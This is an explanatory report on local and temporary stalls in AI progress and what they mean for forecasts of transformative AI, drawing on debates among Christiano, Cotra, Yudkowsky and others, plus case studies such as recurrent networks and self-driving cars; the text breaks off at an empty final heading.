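# Local and temporary stalls in AI progress and what they mean for forecasts of transformative AI

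## What counts as a stall in AI progress

A stall in AI progress is a period in which a named measure of AI capability improves far more slowly than its earlier trend, or not at all. A local stall affects one domain, method or developer while progress continues elsewhere. A temporary stall is followed by renewed progress. A stall that outlasts the period a forecast covers is a permanent plateau, which has quite different consequences. Writers on AI forums sometimes call a local or temporary stall a "crap-out". More commonly, people say that AI has "hit a wall". The newsletter post *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* credits Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, with saying this of deep learning in March 2022. Neither expression has a fixed definition, so people who agree about every test score can still disagree about whether AI has stalled.

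Stalls matter in this report because they affect forecasts of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can test for that directly, so forecasters often use a proxy, such as AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs. Some proxies concern what AI systems can do and others concern what happens to the economy, and the two kinds can be met at different times. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, three researchers who write on the future of AI, debated the matter online in September 2021. Christiano expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on world output until it could bypass the ordinary economy. If businesses are slow to adopt AI, the date moves back on an economic proxy but not necessarily on a capability proxy.

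A timeline forecast attaches probabilities to dates. A hypothetical forecaster might give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2050. The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The median date is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2036. The distribution includes futures with long stalls, short stalls and no stalls, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is.

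A scenario follows only one possible future, so a scenario without a stall is not a forecast that no stall will happen. The best-known recent example is AI 2027, a detailed narrative by a team of forecasters under Daniel Kokotajlo. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a member of the team described a trade-off in which a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular hypothesis is unlikely. Ten independent details that each have an 80% chance of being right have about an 11% chance of all being right. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing. By publication his median had moved somewhat later, though the team still thought the scenario's year was close to the single most likely one.

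### Measure, trend, scope and duration

Deciding whether a period was a stall requires choosing what to measure, which earlier trend to compare it with, how much of the field to include, and how long the slowdown must last.

Whether progress has stalled can depend entirely on the measure chosen. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman, Yudkowsky gave an example from computer chips. Around 2000, people were impressed by processor clock speeds that rose year after year. Then that steady rise stopped, but the number of transistors on a chip, which is the usual measure in Moore's law, kept growing. Yudkowsky complained that people redrew their graphs afterwards so that some version of the law survived, even though home computers, which had become much faster between 1990 and 2000, did not do so between 2010 and 2020. This complaint applies much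 less to someone who chooses the measure before seeing the data.

A trend is the rate of improvement found by fitting a line or curve to past data, including any stalls in those data. When Yudkowsky objected that optimistic forecasts leave out the disasters that fill real history, Shulman answered that the historical figures for economic growth and AI progress already contain "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". For example, Christiano put progress in computer Go at about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015, an average that is compatible with flat years within the period. A flat stretch breaks the trend only if it is longer or flatter than earlier ones in the series.

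A fitted trend also lets us measure departures from it in units of time. Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, ended up about ten years ahead of the schedule implied by earlier Go programs, and a stall can likewise be measured in months or years behind schedule. Confidence in a trend can depend on how far it is extrapolated. Shulman was fairly confident that scaling laws, the regularities that connect a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, would hold for another couple of factors of ten because they had already held over eight or nine, but he was not confident that they would hold for ten more.

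There is no agreed threshold for "far more slowly", but a year's growth can be compared with the trend by counting doublings. Suppose a measure has been doubling every six months, or twice a year. If it rises by only 20% over the following year, that is log₂(1.2), or about 0.26 of a doubling. This is about 13% of the trend rate, and most people would call it a stall. If it rises by 150%, that is about 1.32 doublings, or 66% of the trend rate. Forecasters should take note of this slowdown, but "stall" would be too strong a word for it.

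The most useful disagreement in the 2021 debate between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky was about scope. In a later session, Yudkowsky said that trends in one fixed technology often break down, while trends across several technologies occasionally break upward, when someone finds a new algorithm as important as the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. He also said that metrics people can game tend to stay on track but lose their connection with whatever made them interesting. On this view, a method can stall without the field stalling, provided that a successor method arrives in time. Christiano thought progress came mostly from larger models and many small improvements, but he accepted that the opposite pattern, in which adding layers "gets stuck" and a clever idea then produces dramatic results, would support Yudkowsky's view.

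Whether a stall matters for forecasts of transformative AI also depends on its scope. A contributor to the forum dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* moved towards earlier dates partly because of an argument he found in AI 2027, that language models do not need steady progress on all fronts as long as they keep improving in certain key capabilities. If that is right, a stall in literary style, for example, could last for years and barely change the date. *A Bear Case* expects no currently known avenue of improvement to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals people across intellectual work). Yet it does not say that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, will "plateau". It expects progress there to continue and asks along which dimensions. Somebody who holds this view can therefore see scores rise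 without moving their forecast to an earlier date.

A slow patch must also last too long for ordinary scatter in the data, or the wait for the next model, to explain it. *Will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, where people bet on future events, addresses all four matters. It concerns the "underlying capabilities" of AI systems and leaves out their economic impact. It takes the pace of 2021–2023 as the earlier trend and deep learning as a whole as the scope. The wall must have appeared by the end of 2025, and the question is to be judged after a further year of hindsight. Its measure is weak because the question's creator will decide by his own reading of consensus opinion, with polling if necessary, and opinion may follow disappointment with products as much as it follows capability.

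### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Two numerical measures avoid that weakness. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The horizon has tended to grow exponentially, so its trend is expressed as a doubling time, and a stall appears as a sharp increase in that time.

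The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its researchers jointly estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This lets them place models on one scale even if the models were not tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The ECI trend is measured in points per year.

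The two measures can give different results. If models improved greatly over a year at long programming tasks but hardly at all at anything else, the time horizon would show much more progress than the ECI, and both results would be correct.

### Slow adoption and other things that look like stalls

The most common confusion is between a system that cannot do a task and a system that nobody is using to do it. Yudkowsky's example in 2021 was a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations. He called such a car economically almost worthless in existing cities, but thought that people could gain a great deal by building new, fenced cities where these were the only cars on the road. No one was doing so. A count of driverless journeys would have shown very little progress whether the cars were bad or people had simply not built cities to suit them. When the discussion turned to why the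 language model GPT-3 had so few applications, Christiano replied that its "being dumb" mattered far more than its failure to cover every case. Either explanation can account for low use, and only a test of the system itself can distinguish them.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread gradually, to imagine an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be very convincing evidence, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Such an agent would count as progress in capability even if nobody had adopted it. He added that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable enough, and he wanted researchers to measure reliability separately from capability. Under that proposal,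 a model could improve steadily in what it can do when an attempt succeeds, but stall in how often it succeeds.

Their larger disagreement shows why the distinction matters to a forecast. Narayanan predicts that AI will affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra worries about a period in which these companies use AI almost exclusively to build better AI, so that people outside see little change until late. In her scenario, business adoption figures would look like a stall just when capability was advancing fastest.

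However, slow adoption and a real stall are not entirely separate. Narayanan also argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast they can develop. If he is right, slow adoption can cause a real stall by depriving systems of the experience they would have learned from. Cotra suggests in reply that skills learned in games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work, and Narayanan agreed that substantial transfer of this sort would count against his thesis. The two concepts remain distinct even if one can cause the other, but a forecaster who treats adoption as irrelevant to capability is taking Cotra's side.

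Some measures mix the two. Cotra mentions Steve Newman's proposal to track what share of live issues AI solves, instead of people, on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report faults. Once AI can solve a type of issue, people hand it every issue of that type and are left with the ones it cannot solve. The backlog keeps getting harder, so the measure does not work as a fixed threshold of capability.

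Scores also flatten when a benchmark has little room left at the top, even if the system keeps improving at a steady rate. In the simplest model of test scores, a system with capability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(C−D)). If C rises by one unit every year, a year's improvement takes the score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. Scores also rise slowly near the bottom, where a year's improvement takes them from 2% to 5%. This is why Christiano remarked that hard problems "will be flat for a while and then go up later" and wanted to measure performance across a spectrum of difficulties.

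A simpler error is to mistake a gap between releases for a stall. The best published score can rise only when someone publishes a model, so its graph is flat between releases. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. A graph of only the company's whole-numbered models would be flat for almost three years, although OpenAI released the programming model Codex and then ChatGPT in that time. Including all the leading developers shortens the flat stretches but does not eliminate them.

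An AI winter is a collapse of funding and interest, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, whereas a stall concerns capability. Either may cause the other. Disappointing results can drive funders away, as happened in Britain after the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report of 1973, and the loss of funds then slows research that might have produced better results. But a stall does not have to lead to a winter, because investors may maintain or increase funding if they think a successor method is worth looking for.

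## Temporary stalls and permanent plateaus

A stall ends when something removes its cause. In AI, this has often been a successor method, a new technique that restores progress after an older one has given most of what it can. A stall lasts if nobody finds a successor, if people stop looking for one, or if each new method meets the same obstacle as the last. For example, if language models stopped improving at planning because of a flaw in the transformer, a different neural network architecture might do better. But if they stopped because nobody could reliably tell good plans from bad ones, and so couldn't reward the good ones in training, a different architecture would probably stall at about the same level.

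Whether a stall counts as a permanent plateau depends partly on how far ahead the forecast extends. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. A stall from 1970 to 1990 would have been permanent for that forecast but temporary for one that ran to 2050.

### Successive S-curves

The usual model of how stalls begin and end treats each method as an S-curve. Progress is slow while researchers learn to make the method work, fast once they can scale it up, and slow again when the remaining errors are ones it handles badly. A common formula for the gain after t years is K/(1 + e^(−r(t−m))), where K is the total gain, m is the year the method reaches half of K, and r sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 4.4/r years. In this model, the field's capability is the sum of all the methods'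 curves. If the curves overlap enough, the total rises steadily even though each method levels off.

In a simplified example with straight lines instead of the curves, each method adds 20 points over two years and then nothing, and the next method starts from where the last one stopped.

| End of year | Points if successors come every two years | Points if successors come every three years |
|---|---|---|
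| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 |

With two-year spacing, progress runs at 10 points a year without a break. With three-year spacing, progress stalls for one year in three and averages 6.7 points a year. In general, if a method adds G points over d years and successors come every s years, where s is at least d, progress averages G/s points a year and is stalled for (s − d)/s of the time. In the three-year case, no one can tell from the graph at the end of year 3 whether the next method will arrive in year 4 or year 40.

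Methods that eventually replace older ones often start out worse, so a stall can include the time they need to catch up. In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product to use it. He thinks most of those years went into scaling up, and that a frontier company could give the next method enough computing power almost at once.

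The growth of computing power supports him up to a point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Some of the algorithmic gains might not carry over to a new method, but hardware and investment alone give a factor of 3.75 a year. If investment kept growing during a two-year stall, a new method could start with about 14 times as much computing power as was available when the stall began, and might then recover some of the lost time.

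The model may also exaggerate how uneven progress is. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, and only a few to breakthroughs like the transformer. In one public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants made training 15 times faster with 21 innovations. If these contributed equally, each sped up training by only about 14%. When progress has so many sources, several can stop contributing without causing a noticeable stall.

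### The AI winters and recurrent networks

The AI winters fit the model only loosely, because capability did not always stall when funding collapsed. In the 1960s many researchers had high hopes for perceptrons, simple neural networks that learn from examples. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can only separate its inputs with a single straight boundary, so it cannot learn a rule as simple as "one or the other, but not both". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert emphasised this limitation in a 1969 book. The successor to these perceptrons, the network with several layers, can represent the rule. Astral Codex Ten dates it to 1967, but few researchers knew a good way to train such networks until 1986, almost two decades later, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each connection contributed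 to an error.

Meanwhile, other researchers made progress with expert systems, which apply hand-written rules based on specialists' knowledge. This approach levelled off too. People had to write each new rule and check that it did not conflict with the old ones, so large systems became expensive to maintain. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, and the second AI winter began. Over the following decade, statistical methods that learned from data took over much of the field.

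Yet computer chess kept improving. The program Belle reached master strength in 1983, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. A graph of chess strength would hardly show the second AI winter. The winters are therefore better evidence that one method can stall for decades than that the whole field did. They also count against the idea that new methods arrive at regular intervals. Alexander's list of landmarks on the way to modern language models has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning in 2010, then a gap of only seven years before the transformer.

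Recurrent neural networks are a cleaner test, because researchers have measured how they level off. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The leading kind in the mid-2010s was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its summary loses detail over a long passage, and its training is hard to spread over many chips because each step depends on the one before. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can look back at every earlier word directly. When OpenAI researchers compared the two designs in 2020, LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers but did worse on later words, and they improved less when made larger.

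Amazon researchers who compared LSTMs and transformers on speech found a smaller difference. The part of the error that training can remove fell roughly as computing power to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. At those rates, cutting it to a tenth takes about a million times more computing power with an LSTM and about 120,000 times more with a transformer. LSTMs were much less efficient on this task, but they were still improving as computing power increased.

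The field as a whole hardly paused. Researchers had already added attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to recurrent translation systems in 2014, so the successor was partly in place before recurrent networks reached their limits. Some people argue that without the transformer, the field would have come to regard recurrent networks as a mature technology and stopped enlarging them. Others reply that attention was already so popular that someone would soon have found a similar design. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the case shows that a field can switch methods smoothly, but not how likely that was.

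Some people in the industry expect another new architecture. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that there is one still to be found that will bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs. Marcus treats the remark as a retreat from Altman's earlier confidence and notes that Altman did not claim to have found such an architecture. But anyone who agrees with Altman should expect a plateau in transformer progress to be temporary.

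### The hindsight problem

Alexander's landmarks are all ancestors of today's language models, and anyone who traces a working technology backwards will find that every successor it needed arrived. Suppose that a technology needs three successors, one after another, and that each has a 70% chance of arriving in time. Only about 34% of such technologies will get all three, and someone who studied only those would conclude that successors always arrive.

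Aviation shows what a permanent plateau can look like. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a parable from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. Airliners had been getting faster and larger for many years when Boeing began to develop the 747 in about 1965. Some people expected this to continue until commercial space travel was within reach, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner. The United States ended that programme in 1971. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was noisy and burned a great deal of fuel, and too few people were willing to pay for it. Airliners today fly at about the speed they reached in the 1960s.

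A fairer test would start with all the methods that looked promising at some past date and follow them forward. It would include neural networks, but also expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1980s government programme to build computers for logical reasoning. Many individual methods would fail this test, but the field would do better because it needs only one of them to succeed. If five candidates each have an independent 20% chance of restoring progress, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Having more candidates does not help if a single obstacle blocks all five.

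### Arguments for a lasting plateau

Anyone who predicts a permanent plateau has to believe both that present methods will stop short of transformative AI and that no successor will arrive in time. The best-known arguments support the first belief much more than the second.

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis expects further gains from pretraining to add little to general intelligence, because he thinks skill at predicting text is a poor measure of a model's usefulness. He expects reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, to work where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. He expects little of the resulting skill to transfer to other areas.

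Ruthenis's explanation is that a language model is competent only at scattered problems whose solutions are in its training data, and at problems very similar to them. An autonomous researcher has to stay on course when a task moves far from anything it has memorised. In 2025, he thought models were still about as bad at this as GPT-3.5. He gave little weight to benchmark gains because benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real ones and closer to the training data.

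If all these premises hold, language models will be no more than useful tools. But Ruthenis does not think that many insights are missing, and his rough guess is that someone will find a different approach within 5 to 15 years. His bear case is therefore a long stall in general ability, which would be permanent only for a forecast with a short horizon.

He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. Among the AI results of 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results fall short of solving mathematics, but they are hard to reconcile with a system that works only very close to memorised solutions,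 and the translation counts against his claim that software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough. They are much weaker evidence against his premise about transfer, because he expected reinforcement learning to work in areas like these, where a proof checker can verify a formal proof and tests can catch many errors in a translated program.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a narrower argument in October 2025, about how much computing power reinforcement learning needs. OpenAI had published two graphs of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Using 100 times more computing power to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would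 take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. This roughly agrees with a later graph that also covered the next model, o3, in which scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

The pattern is easier to see in odds. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which is 16 times higher. That gain takes four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, so each one doubles the odds on average. Each tenfold increase in computing power spent on answering multiplies the odds by about four.

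Such poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the computing power for training. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. For a model like xAI's Grok 4, which already used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, this would take five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that the gains available from modest increases in computing power were nearly over. Further progress would have to come more from letting models think for longer, which users would have to pay for every time.

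Ord's evidence is a few graphs, mostly from one company and with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and he called his conversion into GPT-sized steps an educated guess. But one of his expectations has held up. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, have started to match and overtake pretraining in computing power, which is the point at which Ord expected costs to climb. They also find that today's models plateau fairly quickly when given more and more time to think.

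Still, the calculation assumes that the methods do not become more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. In Ord's example, an early reasoning model's reasoning was about 30 times longer, and at that rate falling costs would offset the increase in about two and a half years. Developers can also let a model think for a long time and then train its successor on the best answers, much as AlphaZero improved by learning from its own searches. This may not work everywhere, because careless training on a model's own output can make the next model worse. Even if Ord is right about reinforcement learning, progress would stall in one method while others were still improving.

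Ege Erdil, a forecaster at Epoch AI, came closer to arguing that no successor would arrive in time. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, compared three forecasters' median estimates of the time until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Cotra used a model that asks how much computing power transformative AI needs and when developers will have it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model of this kind had captured all or most of what mattered, in which case he would more or less agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would fall back on the long timescales that suit a technology people think possible but have no concrete plan to build.

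Erdil's late median depends on the assumption that automating those jobs would probably take many decades if scaling fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute-based model gives an 85% chance of automating them within 40 years, and that Erdil thinks the model is equally likely to hold or fail. If his overall chance is 50%, the chance if the model fails must be only 15%.

Cotra replied that scaling is a broad category, ranging from agents built from language models to attempts to simulate evolution, with many messier possibilities in between, so one version can fail while another works. This is a good answer to the claim that there is only one path, but if the next approach had to simulate evolution, it might need so much computing power that the stall would still last for decades.

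Having no concrete plan doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. Neural-network researchers had no good plan in 1970 and waited for many years, but nobody had a plan for the transformer in 2010 either, and it came seven years later. Not knowing the path is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but not to put the middle of that range late. Erdil himself acknowledged that a forecaster has to choose some typical timescale.

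### How long a successor might take

Alexander uses Lindy's law to suggest a timescale for the next breakthrough. The law is a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, if the last breakthrough of a certain size came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is a/(a + t). Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding waits are about 5, 16 and 48 years.

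Alexander emphasises the short end of these ranges. Even if AGI needs a new paradigm, he argues, there is a 25% chance that one arrives in the next three to five years, about when people who think language models are enough expect AGI. But the same formula leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another transformer, or more than 48 for another deep learning. The long tail comes from the choice of formula. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year and the median wait were still nine years, there would be a 25% chance of waiting more than 18 years, rather than 27.

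He considers Lindy's law too pessimistic, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them. The usual objection is that discoveries get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that if AI systems become as good as human researchers and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, it will take little more than a year before 18 times as many of them can be run. However, these AI systems would still have to wait for experiments. The reply also doesn't apply if AI levels off before it can do research, which makes a plateau below that level harder to escape than one above it.

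Alexander also argues that AI companies have little reason to gamble on other approaches while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the alternatives they already knew about, and then progress would resume from where it had left off. Genewein and colleagues agree that a paradigm shift would probably be a response to hitting a ceiling, and they describe several candidates, including chips modelled on the brain and models trained by reinforcement learning from the start. But they consider the timing and effects of such a shift nearly impossible to predict. The history of multi-layer networks is a reason to doubt that a few months would be enough, since companies could have a promising idea without knowing how to make it work. They would also need enough money to keep looking.

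### Stalling at human level

A plateau exactly at human level would need a special explanation. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that, on virtually all tasks, outperforms large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years. A wide range of ability separates the two. If progress could stop anywhere, stopping in the narrow band around the typical person would be a coincidence, unless some obstacle lay there.

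Even if each system stopped improving at human level, groups of them might surpass it. Developers can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, run the copies faster, and let them share information much more quickly than people can. A company that could run 10,000 human-level systems could run 10 million after three years if effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think it likely that large enough groups would surpass human abilities, at least in the quantity of work they could do. It is unclear how much more intelligent a group would be than its members, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake and some problems are hard to divide.

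Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's contributors, has proposed that AI could meet an "abstraction barrier" near human level. His hypothesis is that systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with all of it limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, AI might approach human level quickly and then advance only as fast as new experiments allowed. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle whether it is right, because a system can prove a difficult theorem using concepts that people have already defined.

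Genewein and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to plateau before human level, perhaps only temporarily, or to pass it fairly smoothly and reach a weak form of superintelligence, than to stop exactly at human level. Stopping there would require several of the obstacles they discuss to be impassable.

The height of a plateau matters to forecasts of transformative AI as much as its length. Systems that matched people across cognitive work could probably do most remote jobs, so a plateau at that level might come too late to prevent transformative AI. A lower plateau would leave some tasks to people, but the work AI could do would still get cheaper. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

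## Stalls confined to one domain

A stall in one domain delays transformative AI only if that domain is a bottleneck, meaning a task or input that limits overall progress however fast the rest improves. Which domains are bottlenecks depends on the outcome being forecast. To automate the whole economy, AI would have to build houses, mend pipes and care for patients, so a long stall in robotics would delay that outcome. AI research happens mostly on computers, so a stall in robotics would barely delay automating it, except by making chip factories and data centres slower to build.

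Cotra used terms from logic to describe this difference in a conversation with Narayanan. The claim that AI will replace every job is a "for all" claim, so the date depends on the slowest field, which could be medicine or law, where adoption is cautious. She was more concerned with a "there exists" claim, that a single use of AI somewhere would become powerful enough to have explosive consequences.

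Suppose an outcome needs three abilities, expected in 2029, 2031 and 2035. A three-year stall in the first would not delay the outcome, because the third would still not arrive until 2035. A five-year stall in the second would delay the outcome by one year, and a three-year stall in the third would delay it by three. This assumes that the abilities develop independently. If the first is the ability to do AI research, a stall there could delay the others too, since forecasters may be counting on AI systems to help develop them.

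### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that cannot run faster limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the remainder does not change, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days of the work tenfold but stalls on the other 10. The project now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the 90 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never run more than 10 times faster.

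| Share of work that stalls | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | If the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The stalled tasks also take up a larger share of the time as everything else speeds up. In the 19-day project, they fill more than half the schedule, up from a tenth before the speedup. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same concern at OpenAI, where hard-to-automate tasks could constrain progress as they fill more of researchers' working time.

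The forum essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* bases a slow scenario on Amdahl's law. In it, AI becomes very good at neatly packaged problems with clear answers, but not at the conceptual breakthroughs that further progress needs, and it only doubles the speed of the people looking for them. Under Amdahl's law, a maximum speedup of two means that half the work does not speed up at all.

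### Getting around a stalled task

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, all of which somebody has to do. The main objection is that researchers can drop a task, or do more of something else instead. The same essay's fast scenario depends on this substitution: AI is still poor at setting research agendas, but companies run so many experiments that they come across useful discoveries anyway.

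How much this helps depends on how well fast work can replace stalled work. Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which it can't replace any. Economists often use a formula that allows some replacement, in which output is proportional to A^0.9 × B^0.1, where A is the amount of fast work and B the amount of stalled work. Under this formula, ten times as much A gives 7.9 times the output, and a hundred times as much gives 63 times, compared with 5.3 and 9.2 times under Amdahl's law. Output has no ceiling under the second formula, so a forecast depends heavily on which of the two the forecaster chooses.

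Research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing, is a useful example. Suppose that 30% of an expert's experiments succeed, but only 10% of an AI system's. The AI system then needs an average of ten experiments for each success, while the expert needs about three. If experiments are almost free, the difference hardly matters. If each one occupies thousands of chips for a week, poor taste triples the computing bill for each success, and computing power becomes the bottleneck instead of taste.

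In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, the host, Oliver Habryka, raised this problem with Kokotajlo. He asked how engineers who worked ten times faster would help if progress came mainly from applying more computing power to existing designs. Kokotajlo replied that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms, and that his own team at OpenAI could go something like ten times faster with such engineers. Cotra agreed that there was more to gain from algorithms, but she doubted that a system that seemed to do an engineer's job would deliver the full tenfold speedup at first.

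If Kokotajlo's half-and-half split is right, Amdahl's law is the wrong formula here, because computing power and algorithms add to progress at the same time rather than one after the other. Making algorithmic progress ten times faster would raise the total pace from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.5 + 5, or 5.5 times the original pace, and there would be no ceiling on the total as algorithmic progress sped up further. But testing new algorithms also takes computing power, so the two are less separate than this sum implies.

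### Self-driving cars

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of his company's rides within five years. Neither happened. Argo AI, which Ford was relying on for the technology, shut down in 2022.

Yet the cars were improving for most of this time. California makes companies report how often a safety driver has to take over from a test car. Google's cars, which became Waymo's, covered about 1,200 miles per takeover in the company's first report, for 2015. The figure rose to 5,100 in 2016, 5,600 in 2017, 11,000 in 2018, 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. On average, it doubled about every 13 months, but it clearly stalled in 2017, growing at about 14% of the trend rate. The measure is crude because companies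 had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted, and they chose where to drive.

The forecasts failed mostly because the cars were much further from driving without human help than people thought. Even at one human takeover every 5,000 miles, a fleet driving a million miles a day would need 200 takeovers daily, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It reported more than 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 across six American metropolitan areas in February 2026. Weekly rides doubled every seven months on average, though they depend on adoption and fleet size as well as capability. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Other developers did worse. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving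 company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a little over a year later.

Waymo succeeded partly by avoiding the hardest version of the task. Its cars drive in areas the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff can give a car guidance when its software is uncertain. This is good evidence that developers can get around a stalled task, but also that doing so can take years, since the cars still had to become safe enough within those areas.

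Cotra drew a similar lesson in 2023. She recalled that five to ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or adversarial situations, and that closing that gap had taken larger systems and a lot of tinkering. Narayanan explains the delay partly by the consequences of errors. He told Cotra that an AI tool that drafts research reports caught on sooner than one that does people's shopping because the report-writing tool does not take costly actions in the world. By that reasoning, self-driving is a poor guide to AI research, where a bad experiment wastes computing power but seldom hurts anyone. It is a better guide to work such as surgery and construction, which full automation of the economy would have to include.

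### ARC-AGI-1

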